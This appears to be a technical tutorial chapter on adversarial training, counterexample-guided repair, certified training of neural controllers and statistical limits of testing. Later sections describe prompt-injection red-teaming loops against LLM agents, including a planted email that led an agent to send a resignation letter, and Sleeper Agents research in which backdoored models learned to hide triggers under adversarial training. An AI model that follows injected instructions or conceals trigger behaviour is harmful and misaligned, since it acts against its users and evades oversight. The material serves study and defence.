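Training against an inexact attack doesn't guarantee robustness. If the inner search found the true maximum loss, and that loss were small enough, no allowed change could fool the network on that example. But PGD finds only some point in S, where the loss can be far below the maximum, so lowering the loss there doesn't put an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training on bounds from a verifier, covered in the next section, does. Even an exact search would guarantee robustness only near the training examples.

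The theory behind the training step has a similar gap. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway and saw the loss on attacked examples fall steadily.

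### From one attack step to many

In an early version of this approach, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network for handwritten digits on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after a single FGSM step. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the direction of the change to the input mattered. However, they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

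Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks against attacks that took many steps. Their digit network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. The results depended heavily on network size. Small networks could learn the digits from ordinary examples, but when the training examples came from PGD, they ended up giving every image the same label.

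### Where image classifiers stand now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 of its models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack. All 98 CIFAR-10 models averaged 53% under attack. The average was 32% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and 47% on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, where the allowed changes were only half as large.

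Better training methods explain only part of the rise from under 50% to 75%. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, point out that the leading entries use very different networks, and that some train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They therefore used more than 20 methods to train the same fairly small network, a ResNet-18, with no extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

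| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM adds more random noise before its single step. NuAT also uses a single step, but penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of a batch. It came within half a percentage point of the best PGD result and took 42% as long. Averaging the weights during training added 6 points to PGD, more than many new training methods gain, and took almost no extra time. With this network and no extra data, none of these methods got much above 50%, so larger networks and more data probably account for much of the leaderboard's progress.

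Training with FGSM can suddenly go wrong, so Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images. The figure for plain FGSM would be much lower if they had tested the final weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network being trained against a one-step attack loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduced this with plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21.

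Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to see what changed. The table compares the last healthy version with the next one.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row gives the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. After the collapse, the FGSM step no longer leads towards failures, so the network is in effect training on clean images. This is called gradient masking, and it also causes short attacks to miss failures. Accuracy against 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD succeeded on most images.

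An engineer who trains with one step should therefore run PGD with at least ten steps on held-out images after every epoch, and sooner if clean accuracy suddenly rises. The agreement between the two directions gives an earlier warning. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, but measurements taken once per epoch miss this drop.

The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the whole line, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, while accuracy against 10-step PGD fell by about 70%. Because the loss doesn't push a drifted network back, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. In a one-step method designed for this purpose, half the runs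 collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

The risk may be smaller when training starts from an existing model. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a small share of the weights in a pretrained image model with FGSM. Training stayed stable for changes below 16/255 with one kind of fine-tuning and below 24/255 with another. A network trained from scratch on the same images collapsed at 8/255. That network had a different design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

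### Robust overfitting

Multi-step attacks usually prevent the sudden collapse, but not a slower decline. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and tracked its error on attacked test images. The error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

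The network's error on attacked training images keeps falling during this time, so a developer who watches only the training loss will see steady progress. The problem shows up as a growing gap between robustness on training images and on held-out ones. The simplest remedy is to keep the weights that did best under attack on the held-out images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the ordinary validation error had levelled off while the error under attack was still changing.

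Stopping early also changes how methods compare. Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with plain PGD and early stopping, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate training method. A new method that beats PGD at the end of training may only be overfitting less, so a fair comparison uses each method's best point in training.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested a recent optimiser that learns faster at first than the standard ones, and still found late overfitting in several runs. The overfitting gets worse when the attack is allowed to change the input more, and is fairly mild at a limit of 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). BETA, a method that gives the attack and the training step different objectives, seems to avoid the problem. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep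 Learning* (2025), it did about as well as other methods when all stopped early, and much better when all ran to the end.

### Lost accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. They suggest that a network needs a more complicated boundary between classes to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side.

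Bunzel's survey gives a similar figure across many models. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models whose exact architecture also has a published result with ordinary training, clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower than that result. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure comes from only ten models. These averages are less controlled than the single comparison by Mądry and colleagues because they combine results from different teams with different training settings.

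The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 0.5%. The extra errors are easier to justify when attacks are likely. For sorting holiday photographs, where attacks are unlikely, the ordinary classifier is probably the better choice.

Training on these failures doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error on unaltered digits fall from 0.94% to 0.84%, because the extra examples reduced ordinary overfitting. A small loss of accuracy can also be a sign that the method has given up robustness. Pan and Yao found that SSAT, a one-step method, had a comparatively high clean accuracy of 66.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 18.8% under AutoAttack. Their own method reached 27.2% under the same attack.

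### Perturbations that were absent from training

Training covers only the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when changes went just beyond that limit.

Other *kinds* of change can be worse. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. The worst-case robustness across these attacks was below the accuracy of random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can search for a change that makes the network wrong, while a random guess is sometimes right. Developers can include several kinds of change in training and count an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them, but they still have to think of each kind in advance.

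A small experiment on quantum computing shows the same effect within one kind of attack. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a network that diagnoses errors in a quantum computer from its error signals. The attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the network went through ten epochs of adversarial training, the same attacker succeeded 16.2% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ordinary signals fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

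The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch against the repaired network. The new attacker found a different main weakness, at another position in the input. The 16.2% therefore measured how well the network resisted an attacker that had learned to exploit the old weights. Judging how much a model has improved after retraining on an attacker's successes requires training a fresh attacker.

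### Attack-and-retrain loops for language models

Developers now use similar loops against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's request. Gradient attacks are hard to use here because the agent alternates between writing text and using tools, and nobody can compute a gradient through a tool. The attacker is usually a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work.

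OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before submitting a final version. In one example, it planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

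OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all users of the browser. It also used the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The account gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it doesn't show how well the training worked.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker that trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In a test against GPT‑5.1, GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's injections to train GPT‑5.6.

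One class of attack, which inserts fake reasoning for the model to continue from, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT‑5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

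Of these figures, the 0.05% is the least informative about attacks in the wild. The test scenarios were new, but the model had already learned GPT‑Red's style from the training attacks. The quantum experiment suggests that a new attacker trained against GPT‑5.6 would do better. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thinks training on attacks makes injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

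### When more successful attacks give a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that picking the attacker with the most successes can backfire. They ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and retrained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful injections. They then tested both retrained models with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The table includes counts from Zorz's account of the experiment, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

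| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate during collection | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful injections collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Retrained model hijacked, worst of three new attacks | 47.5% | 27.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the most reward by using that trick again. Both attackers had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of such examples may therefore teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

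The last row covers only 40 tasks, with 19 hijackings against 11, so luck could account for some of the difference. The researchers had also picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

The PIPETTE system gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to keep working on the user's task, because an agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious can avoid every injection without being useful. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training with PIPETTE and 65% after. Across three models, attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

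### Planted behaviour that training can hide

Attack-and-retrain loops can also leave a failure in place while making it harder to find. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in general but switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives an ordinary example of a trigger, the current year in the model's instructions. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training.

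*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the behaviour survived every method tested. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

A possible reason follows from the min-max formula. Suppose an attacker finds prompts that resemble the trigger and set off the harmful behaviour, but never finds the trigger itself. Training then penalises the behaviour on those prompts. It can reduce the penalty either by removing the behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Both give the same training loss, because the trigger never appears in training. Later tests with similar prompts would not set off the behaviour in either case.

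Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can fail to remove such behaviour once it exists. They planted the behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

Later work has had more success with other methods. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) planted a second, harmless behaviour with a known trigger to try to displace the unknown harmful one, then trained the model to forget the harmless behaviour. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original planted behaviours, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four planted behaviours at once, the first step erased only about 36%. Training the model to forget one known behaviour then removed 52 of the 60 others.

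## Repairing a model until the verifier accepts it

Developers usually stop adversarial training after a fixed number of epochs or once attacks rarely succeed, but neither condition shows that no failures remain. A repair loop ends only when a verifier proves that the model meets the requirement for every input in the set.

The running example shows why a weaker rule isn't enough. The unrepaired network fails from 3.4 to 3.6. Suppose an attack reports the input 3.45, where the margin is −0.25, and an engineer patches the network by adding a "tent", a function that rises in a straight line to a peak and falls back to zero. Three ReLU units make a tent of height 0.5 and half-width 0.05, centred on the failure:

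10R(x − 3.4) − 20R(x − 3.45) + 10R(x − 3.5).

The margin at 3.45 is now +0.25, so the network passes when the reported failure is replayed. But the tent returns to zero by 3.5, where the margin is still −0.5. The patched network fails from about 3.467 to 3.6, so the patch removed only a third of the failing interval.

### The repair loop

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as a problem in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best choice satisfying a condition in every case from some set. The goal is to find weights θ that minimise a cost J(θ) while keeping the margin at zero or above for every allowed input. (They let a margin of zero pass.) The cost can be the ordinary training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Since there are infinitely many inputs, the loop works with a growing list of counterexamples:

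1. Find the cheapest weights that satisfy the requirement at every input on the list.
2. Ask the verifier for an input that breaks the requirement.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose we change only the coefficient −6 in the running example, by as little as possible to get a margin of at least 0.1 at every listed input. If the verifier first returns 3.45, the coefficient rises to about −5.22. The margin at 3.5 is then −0.11, so the verifier rejects the repair. If it now returns 3.5, the coefficient rises to −4.8, the lowest margin in the box is 0.1, and the loop ends. The loop would have needed only one round if the verifier had returned 3.5, the worst input, first.

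If the loop ends and step 1 has found the weights with the lowest objective value, the repair is optimal. An acceptable network must meet every condition on the list as well as others, so none can have a lower objective value. For neural networks, step 1 usually finds only a local minimum, so the repair is optimal only among similar networks.

### When the loop is sure to end

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for some simple models and showed that it can run forever in other cases. The first four rows are for verifiers that always return the worst counterexample.

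| Model | Allowed inputs | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Bounded, with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | No |
| Any of these, if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples | Any | No |

The proofs for the simple models rely on the input set having finitely many corners. With a linear requirement, the worst input of such a model is at a corner or can be moved to one without raising the margin. So the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already on the list. The current weights satisfy the requirement at that corner, and since no other input is worse, they satisfy it everywhere.

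When inputs are unbounded, the loop can run forever, even for a network with a single weight θ. Consider a network whose margin is R(θ − x) + R(−θ) − 1 and whose cost is R(−θ), where x can be any real number. If θ starts at 0, the verifier can return x = 0, where the margin is −1. Raising θ to 1 removes this failure and keeps the cost at 0. The verifier can then return x = 1, θ rises to 2, and so on. At θ = −1 the margin is never negative, but the loop doesn't reach this solution because its cost is 1, and the loop always finds a positive weight that removes the failures found so far at a cost of 0.

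Bounded inputs rule out this kind of escape, but the proof by corners doesn't work for neural networks, because the worst input may be anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change.

Two extra conditions would guarantee that the loop ends. Every repair must leave a margin of at least c at the listed inputs, and no network in the loop can have a margin that changes faster than L per unit of distance. Each new counterexample must then be more than c/L away from all the earlier ones, and a bounded box has room for only finitely many such points. That number can still be huge. With c = 0.01 and L = 5, the points can be 0.002 apart, so a range of length 4 holds about 2,000 of them, and a five-dimensional box with sides of that length holds about 3 × 10¹⁶.

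Even for a linear model, repair can go on forever if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. Suppose the margin θ − x must be nonnegative for every x between 0 and 1, and each repair chooses the smallest |θ| that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. The solution is θ = 1, and a verifier that returned the worst input, x = 1, would lead there in one round. But a verifier could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair would raise θ only to the latest counterexample, so θ would never exceed 1/2.

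### Attacks and verifiers inside the loop

This last result could be a problem for repair with most verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample they find. To test whether it matters in practice, Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one.

Searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer, and stopping early was usually faster overall on the larger networks. With a three-hour limit, the early-stopping version repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that broke a rule about distant, slow intruders, while the other version repaired 28. Some repairs in the wider experiments failed because time ran out or step 1 couldn't remove the listed failures, but none showed signs of an endless loop.

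They also tried running an attack first in each round and calling the verifier only when the attack found nothing. On 50 repairs of a small digit classifier, PGD with ten random starts gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, and the early-stopping verifier alone was fastest in 26%. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations, which can save rounds. On ACAS Xu, PGD generally found no counterexamples. Another attack, SpecAttack, did find them and was also about ten times as fast as the verifier, but it sometimes led to more rounds or to networks that took longer to verify. The time an attack saves in one round therefore doesn't reliably predict how much time it saves over the whole repair.

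The repaired networks still performed well. The digit classifier's median accuracy was about 97.5% after repair, compared with 97% before, and the median repaired ACAS Xu network gave the same advice as the original on at least 99.5% of the test inputs. However, the digit classifier's guarantees were narrow, because each repair covered small changes to only 25 images.

### Counterexamples as training data

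A simpler way to carry out step 1 is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train again. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues developed this idea for image recognition in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). As in the emergency braking example, a program generates road scenes from a few features, but here it also keeps the pictures that the model gets wrong and records their features in an "error table". The program can then analyse the table to find what the failures have in common and generate more pictures of that kind for training. The researchers reported better results than with standard ways of enlarging a data set. Their method doesn't produce a proof, so it can't show that training has removed every failure.

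Adding data also doesn't force the model to get the new examples right. Boetius and colleagues tested repair methods on database indexes that used linear regression to predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000. Each prediction had to be within 100 places. Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the data and refits the model, repaired 30% of the models. SpecRepair, which increases the penalty for a violation until the violation disappears, repaired 58%.

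Because the worst inputs are at corners, the researchers could then write out all the conditions at once and solve them exactly. This method repaired 72% of the models. It finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28% could not be repaired, and Ouroboros had repaired fewer than half of the models that could be. Refitting minimises the average error, so a model can still break the limit at a few inputs if that improves its predictions elsewhere.

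### Controllers with a certificate

The verifier usually has to accept a controller together with a certificate function. For stability, the certificate is usually a Lyapunov function V, which must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and must decrease at every step.

In a simple example, the system's state is a single number x. Each step multiplies x by 1.2, and then the controller can add or subtract at most 1. If the controller adds −0.5x whenever that is within its limit, the next state is 0.7x for any x between −2 and 2, and V(x) = x² falls to 49% of its previous value. Above 2, the controller subtracts the full 1, so the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. The same holds on the negative side, so every run that starts between −5 and 5 settles at zero. The set of such starting states is called the region of attraction.

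At x = 6 the next state is 6.2, and no controller with this limit can do better. Training can't remove that counterexample, so the engineer has to claim a smaller region. The condition to verify therefore includes a threshold ρ. Li and colleagues write x′ for the next state and require, for every x in a box B:

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B.

Here κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. In the example, if any drop in V is enough, ρ = 25 gives the region from −5 to 5. Requiring a 10% drop shrinks the region to just under 4 on each side of zero. The condition also requires x′ to stay in B because the proof covers only that box. Once the condition holds, a run that starts with V below ρ never leaves the region.

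A barrier function certifies safety instead of stability. The function, h, is zero or positive on the safe states and may fall no faster than α·h for some constant α. If α = 2, h can fall at a rate of up to 6 when it equals 3, but only up to 0.2 when it equals 0.1. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and can't fall at all, so the system can't cross. In many systems, the rate of change depends linearly on the control, so checking only the extreme actions is enough to tell whether any permitted action meets this condition. With two motors, the best action is one of the four combinations of their limits.

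### Learning the controller and certificate together

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, described an early version of counterexample-guided synthesis with neural networks. Their systems change continuously, so V must have a negative rate of change along every path instead of falling at each step. The loop has three parts:

- The learner adjusts the controller and a neural network for V by gradient descent. Its loss, averaged over a set of sampled states, adds up the amounts by which V is negative and by which V is rising, plus the square of V at the resting point.
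- The checker is dReal, a solver for formulas about real numbers. It looks for a state where V isn't positive or isn't falling, leaving out a tiny ball around the resting point where rounding causes trouble.
- The loop stops when dReal proves that no such state exists. Otherwise the states it returns join the samples, and the learner continues.

dReal is a verifier in the sense used here, although Chang and colleagues call it a falsifier. Like Charon, it may return a state that comes close to violating the conditions but doesn't. This is harmless because the state is just added to the training samples.

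The table gives the running times, apparently in seconds.

| System | State variables | Learning | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Balancing two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of linear-quadratic regulators, classical controllers designed by treating the system as linear near its resting point. On the last two systems, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those proofs are weaker. The method also relied on starting from the classical controller, because learning from random control settings rarely worked.

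Later work replaced most calls to a solver with gradient attacks. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) searched for counterexamples with PGD during training and ran α,β-CROWN at the end. It also handled controllers that receive only sensor readings and must estimate the state from them, so the verifier has to cover every possible estimation error as well as every state. The hardest system was a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane (a 2D quadrotor) and measures distances with a laser sensor. Training took about 8 minutes and verification 8.9 hours.

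They also found a bug in the code for an earlier method that had seemed to work on a six-variable model of a vertical take-off aircraft. After they fixed it, training no longer succeeded. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still describes training and certifying the two functions together as challenging.

### Training on bounds instead of points

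The 8.9 hours reflect a weakness of training on counterexamples, because the training removes failures at individual points but the verifier needs tight limits over whole boxes. A network can be correct at every point while its limits are too loose to prove it. In the repaired running example, the true minimum is 0.5 but the limit is only −1.

Certified training puts the limit itself into the loss. This is possible because bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the training software can calculate how each weight affects the result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, divide the input space into boxes Bᵢ. With F for the margin and F_low(Bᵢ) for its guaranteed lower limit on a box, their loss is

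average over i of [max(0, c − F_low(Bᵢ)) + λ · max(0, c − F(xᵢ))] + region term.

The first part is zero only when the limit on every box is at least c, a small positive number. The second part makes the method a hybrid, because xᵢ is the worst point that ten steps of PGD find in the box. It helps training remove most real failures quickly, which leaves the first part mainly to make the network provable. The region term penalises networks whose region of attraction is too small. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, and the certificate would then cover almost no states.

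Shi and colleagues also split boxes during training. After each epoch, they halve every box they can't yet verify using the limits, choosing the cut that lowers the loss most. In the repaired example, ignoring c, the loss from the limits is 1 on [0, 4]. After one cut, it is 0 on [0, 2] and 0.5 on [2, 4]. After another cut, it is 0 everywhere, even though the weights haven't changed.

Without enough splitting, training has to change the network to tighten the limits, even where the network already meets the requirement. This is one reason certified training lowers accuracy, since a simpler function is easier to bound but may fit the data less well. Image classifiers have too many inputs for this kind of splitting, and certified training has generally lowered their accuracy on unaltered images much more than adversarial training has. For a controller with a few state variables, splitting can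 avoid much of this loss, but it makes training slower. For the quadrotor with a fully known state, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million.

### How much faster the proofs become

The table uses results from Shi and colleagues to compare certified training with the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues. Both used α,β-CROWN for the final proof. "Sensors only" means that the controller has to estimate the state.

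| System | Proof time: counterexamples / certified | Training and proof: counterexamples / certified | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min | 2.1× |
| Inverted pendulum, sensors only | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min | 2.0× |
| Path tracking | 39 s / 3.0 s | 13.1 min / 3.4 min | 1.1× |
| 2D quadrotor | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.24 h / 1.51 h | 16.5× |
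| 2D quadrotor, sensors only | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.02 h / 2.8 h | 164× |

Certified training made every proof faster, but on two of the five systems the extra training took at least as long as the time it saved. Better networks explain only part of the speedup. Shi and colleagues also gave the verifier the boxes from training, so it didn't have to start splitting from scratch. Without those boxes, the proof for the ordinary quadrotor took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the proof for the sensors-only version didn't finish in 12 hours.

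The region's growth is measured by volume, which exaggerates differences when there are many variables. The sensors-only quadrotor has eight variables, counting the estimation errors, so a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of the box that the verifier checked.

In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup, with a 2D quadrotor model from certified training verifying five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples. The results from Shi and colleagues imply speedups of about 80 and 11 for the two quadrotor versions. The tutorial doesn't describe the models or settings behind its figure, so the reason for the gap isn't clear, though changes to the verifier could be part of it. According to the α,β-CROWN team's account in Kaulen and colleagues, a 2025 addition called Clip-and-Verify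 can more than halve the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

All these systems are small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests a faster branch-and-bound method on six systems with disturbances, but reports that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Certified training doesn't guarantee that the final proof will succeed. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, up to 6% of the boxes still had limits too loose for a proof when training ended, and α,β-CROWN had to split them further. If that fails, an engineer can continue training on the unproved boxes or lower ρ and certify a smaller region.

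## What a search that finds nothing shows

Engineers often have to make a decision when the attack finds nothing and the verifier runs out of time. A failed attack is some evidence that the requirement holds, but its strength depends on how often the attack succeeds when there is a failure to find. If p is the chance beforehand that the requirement is false, and d is the attack's detection rate, the chance that it is still false after a failed attack is

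p(1 − d) / (1 − p·d).

With p = 0.4 and d = 0.9, as in the earlier example, this is 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. Other detection rates give very different answers for the same p.

| Detection rate d | Chance that the requirement is still false |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0 | 40% |

For a new network, the detection rate d is only a guess. Suppose an engineer thinks the attack is equally likely to work normally (d = 0.9) or to be useless (d = 0), for example because of gradient masking. The average detection rate is then 0.45, so a failed attack leaves a 27% chance that the requirement is false.

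Running the same attack again hardly helps. If d were certainly 0.9 and the runs were independent, a second failed attack would reduce the chance that a counterexample exists from 6% to 0.7%. Given the doubt about d, the chance falls only from 27% to 25%, and further runs can't bring it below 25%, because the attack may be useless, in which case it fails every time. The engineer would learn more from a different kind of attack.

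Engineers can estimate d by running the attack on networks with known failures, but the estimate may not hold for a new network. For example, SuperSimple found most of the violations that the winner found in the 2026 verification contest, but none of the 45 on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Such estimates also tend to be too high because they leave out failures that no tool has found.

### The 3/n bound

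Random testing allows a calculation that doesn't need p or d. If each test independently fails with probability q, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest plausible q, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. If 1,500 random simulations all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of such simulations fail. This means that if the true failure rate were 0.2% or higher, 1,500 passes in a row would happen at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.2% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed before running the simulations.

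The bound improves slowly. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs requires three million passing simulations, which would take more than 300 years of computing at one hour each.

The tests must also be independent, so the formula doesn't apply to 1,500 simulations chosen by an optimiser, where each choice depends on earlier results. It can apply to whole runs of the optimiser. If ten independent runs all find nothing, the exact version of the bound puts the chance that a single run finds a counterexample below 26%. This bound is weak, and it describes the optimiser more than the controller.

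The same calculation helps estimate a detection rate. If an attack finds all 30 failures in a test set, it may still miss up to about 10% of failures of the same kind.

### Rare failures and different inputs

The 3/n bound limits how often failures occur, but a requirement is false if it fails even once. If we narrowed the failing interval in the running example to one millionth of the box, 1,500 random tests would miss it 99.85% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.2% of inputs fail, but the requirement would still be false.

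The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. For example, Khandait and colleagues report that random search needed an average of 4.1 simulations to break AT52, the second-gear requirement for the automatic transmission, with free-form inputs and 74.1 with a prescribed input format. Those averages suggest that about 24% of free-form inputs and 1.3% of prescribed-format inputs break the requirement, although the car is the same.

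Neither percentage predicts how often a real driver would cause a failure, because drivers don't choose the throttle and brake at random. Rare combinations can be easy to reach on purpose. Random search never broke AT1, the speed limit of 120, in 15,000 simulations, so probably fewer than 0.02% of inputs break it. But a language model found one of those inputs on its first try.

### Estimating the failing share with Part-X

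Random testing treats every part of the input space alike. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, try to get more from each simulation by using the size of the margin as well as its sign. Part-X estimates the share of the input space that fails, as follows:

1. Simulate a few inputs spread across the box and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin and its own uncertainty at every untried input.
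2. Simulate more inputs where the model expects low margins.
3. Use the model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible margins in the box. If even the lowest is positive, label the box "satisfying". If even the highest is negative, label it "violating".
4. If neither applies, cut the box and repeat the procedure on each part. Keep testing the labelled boxes too, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
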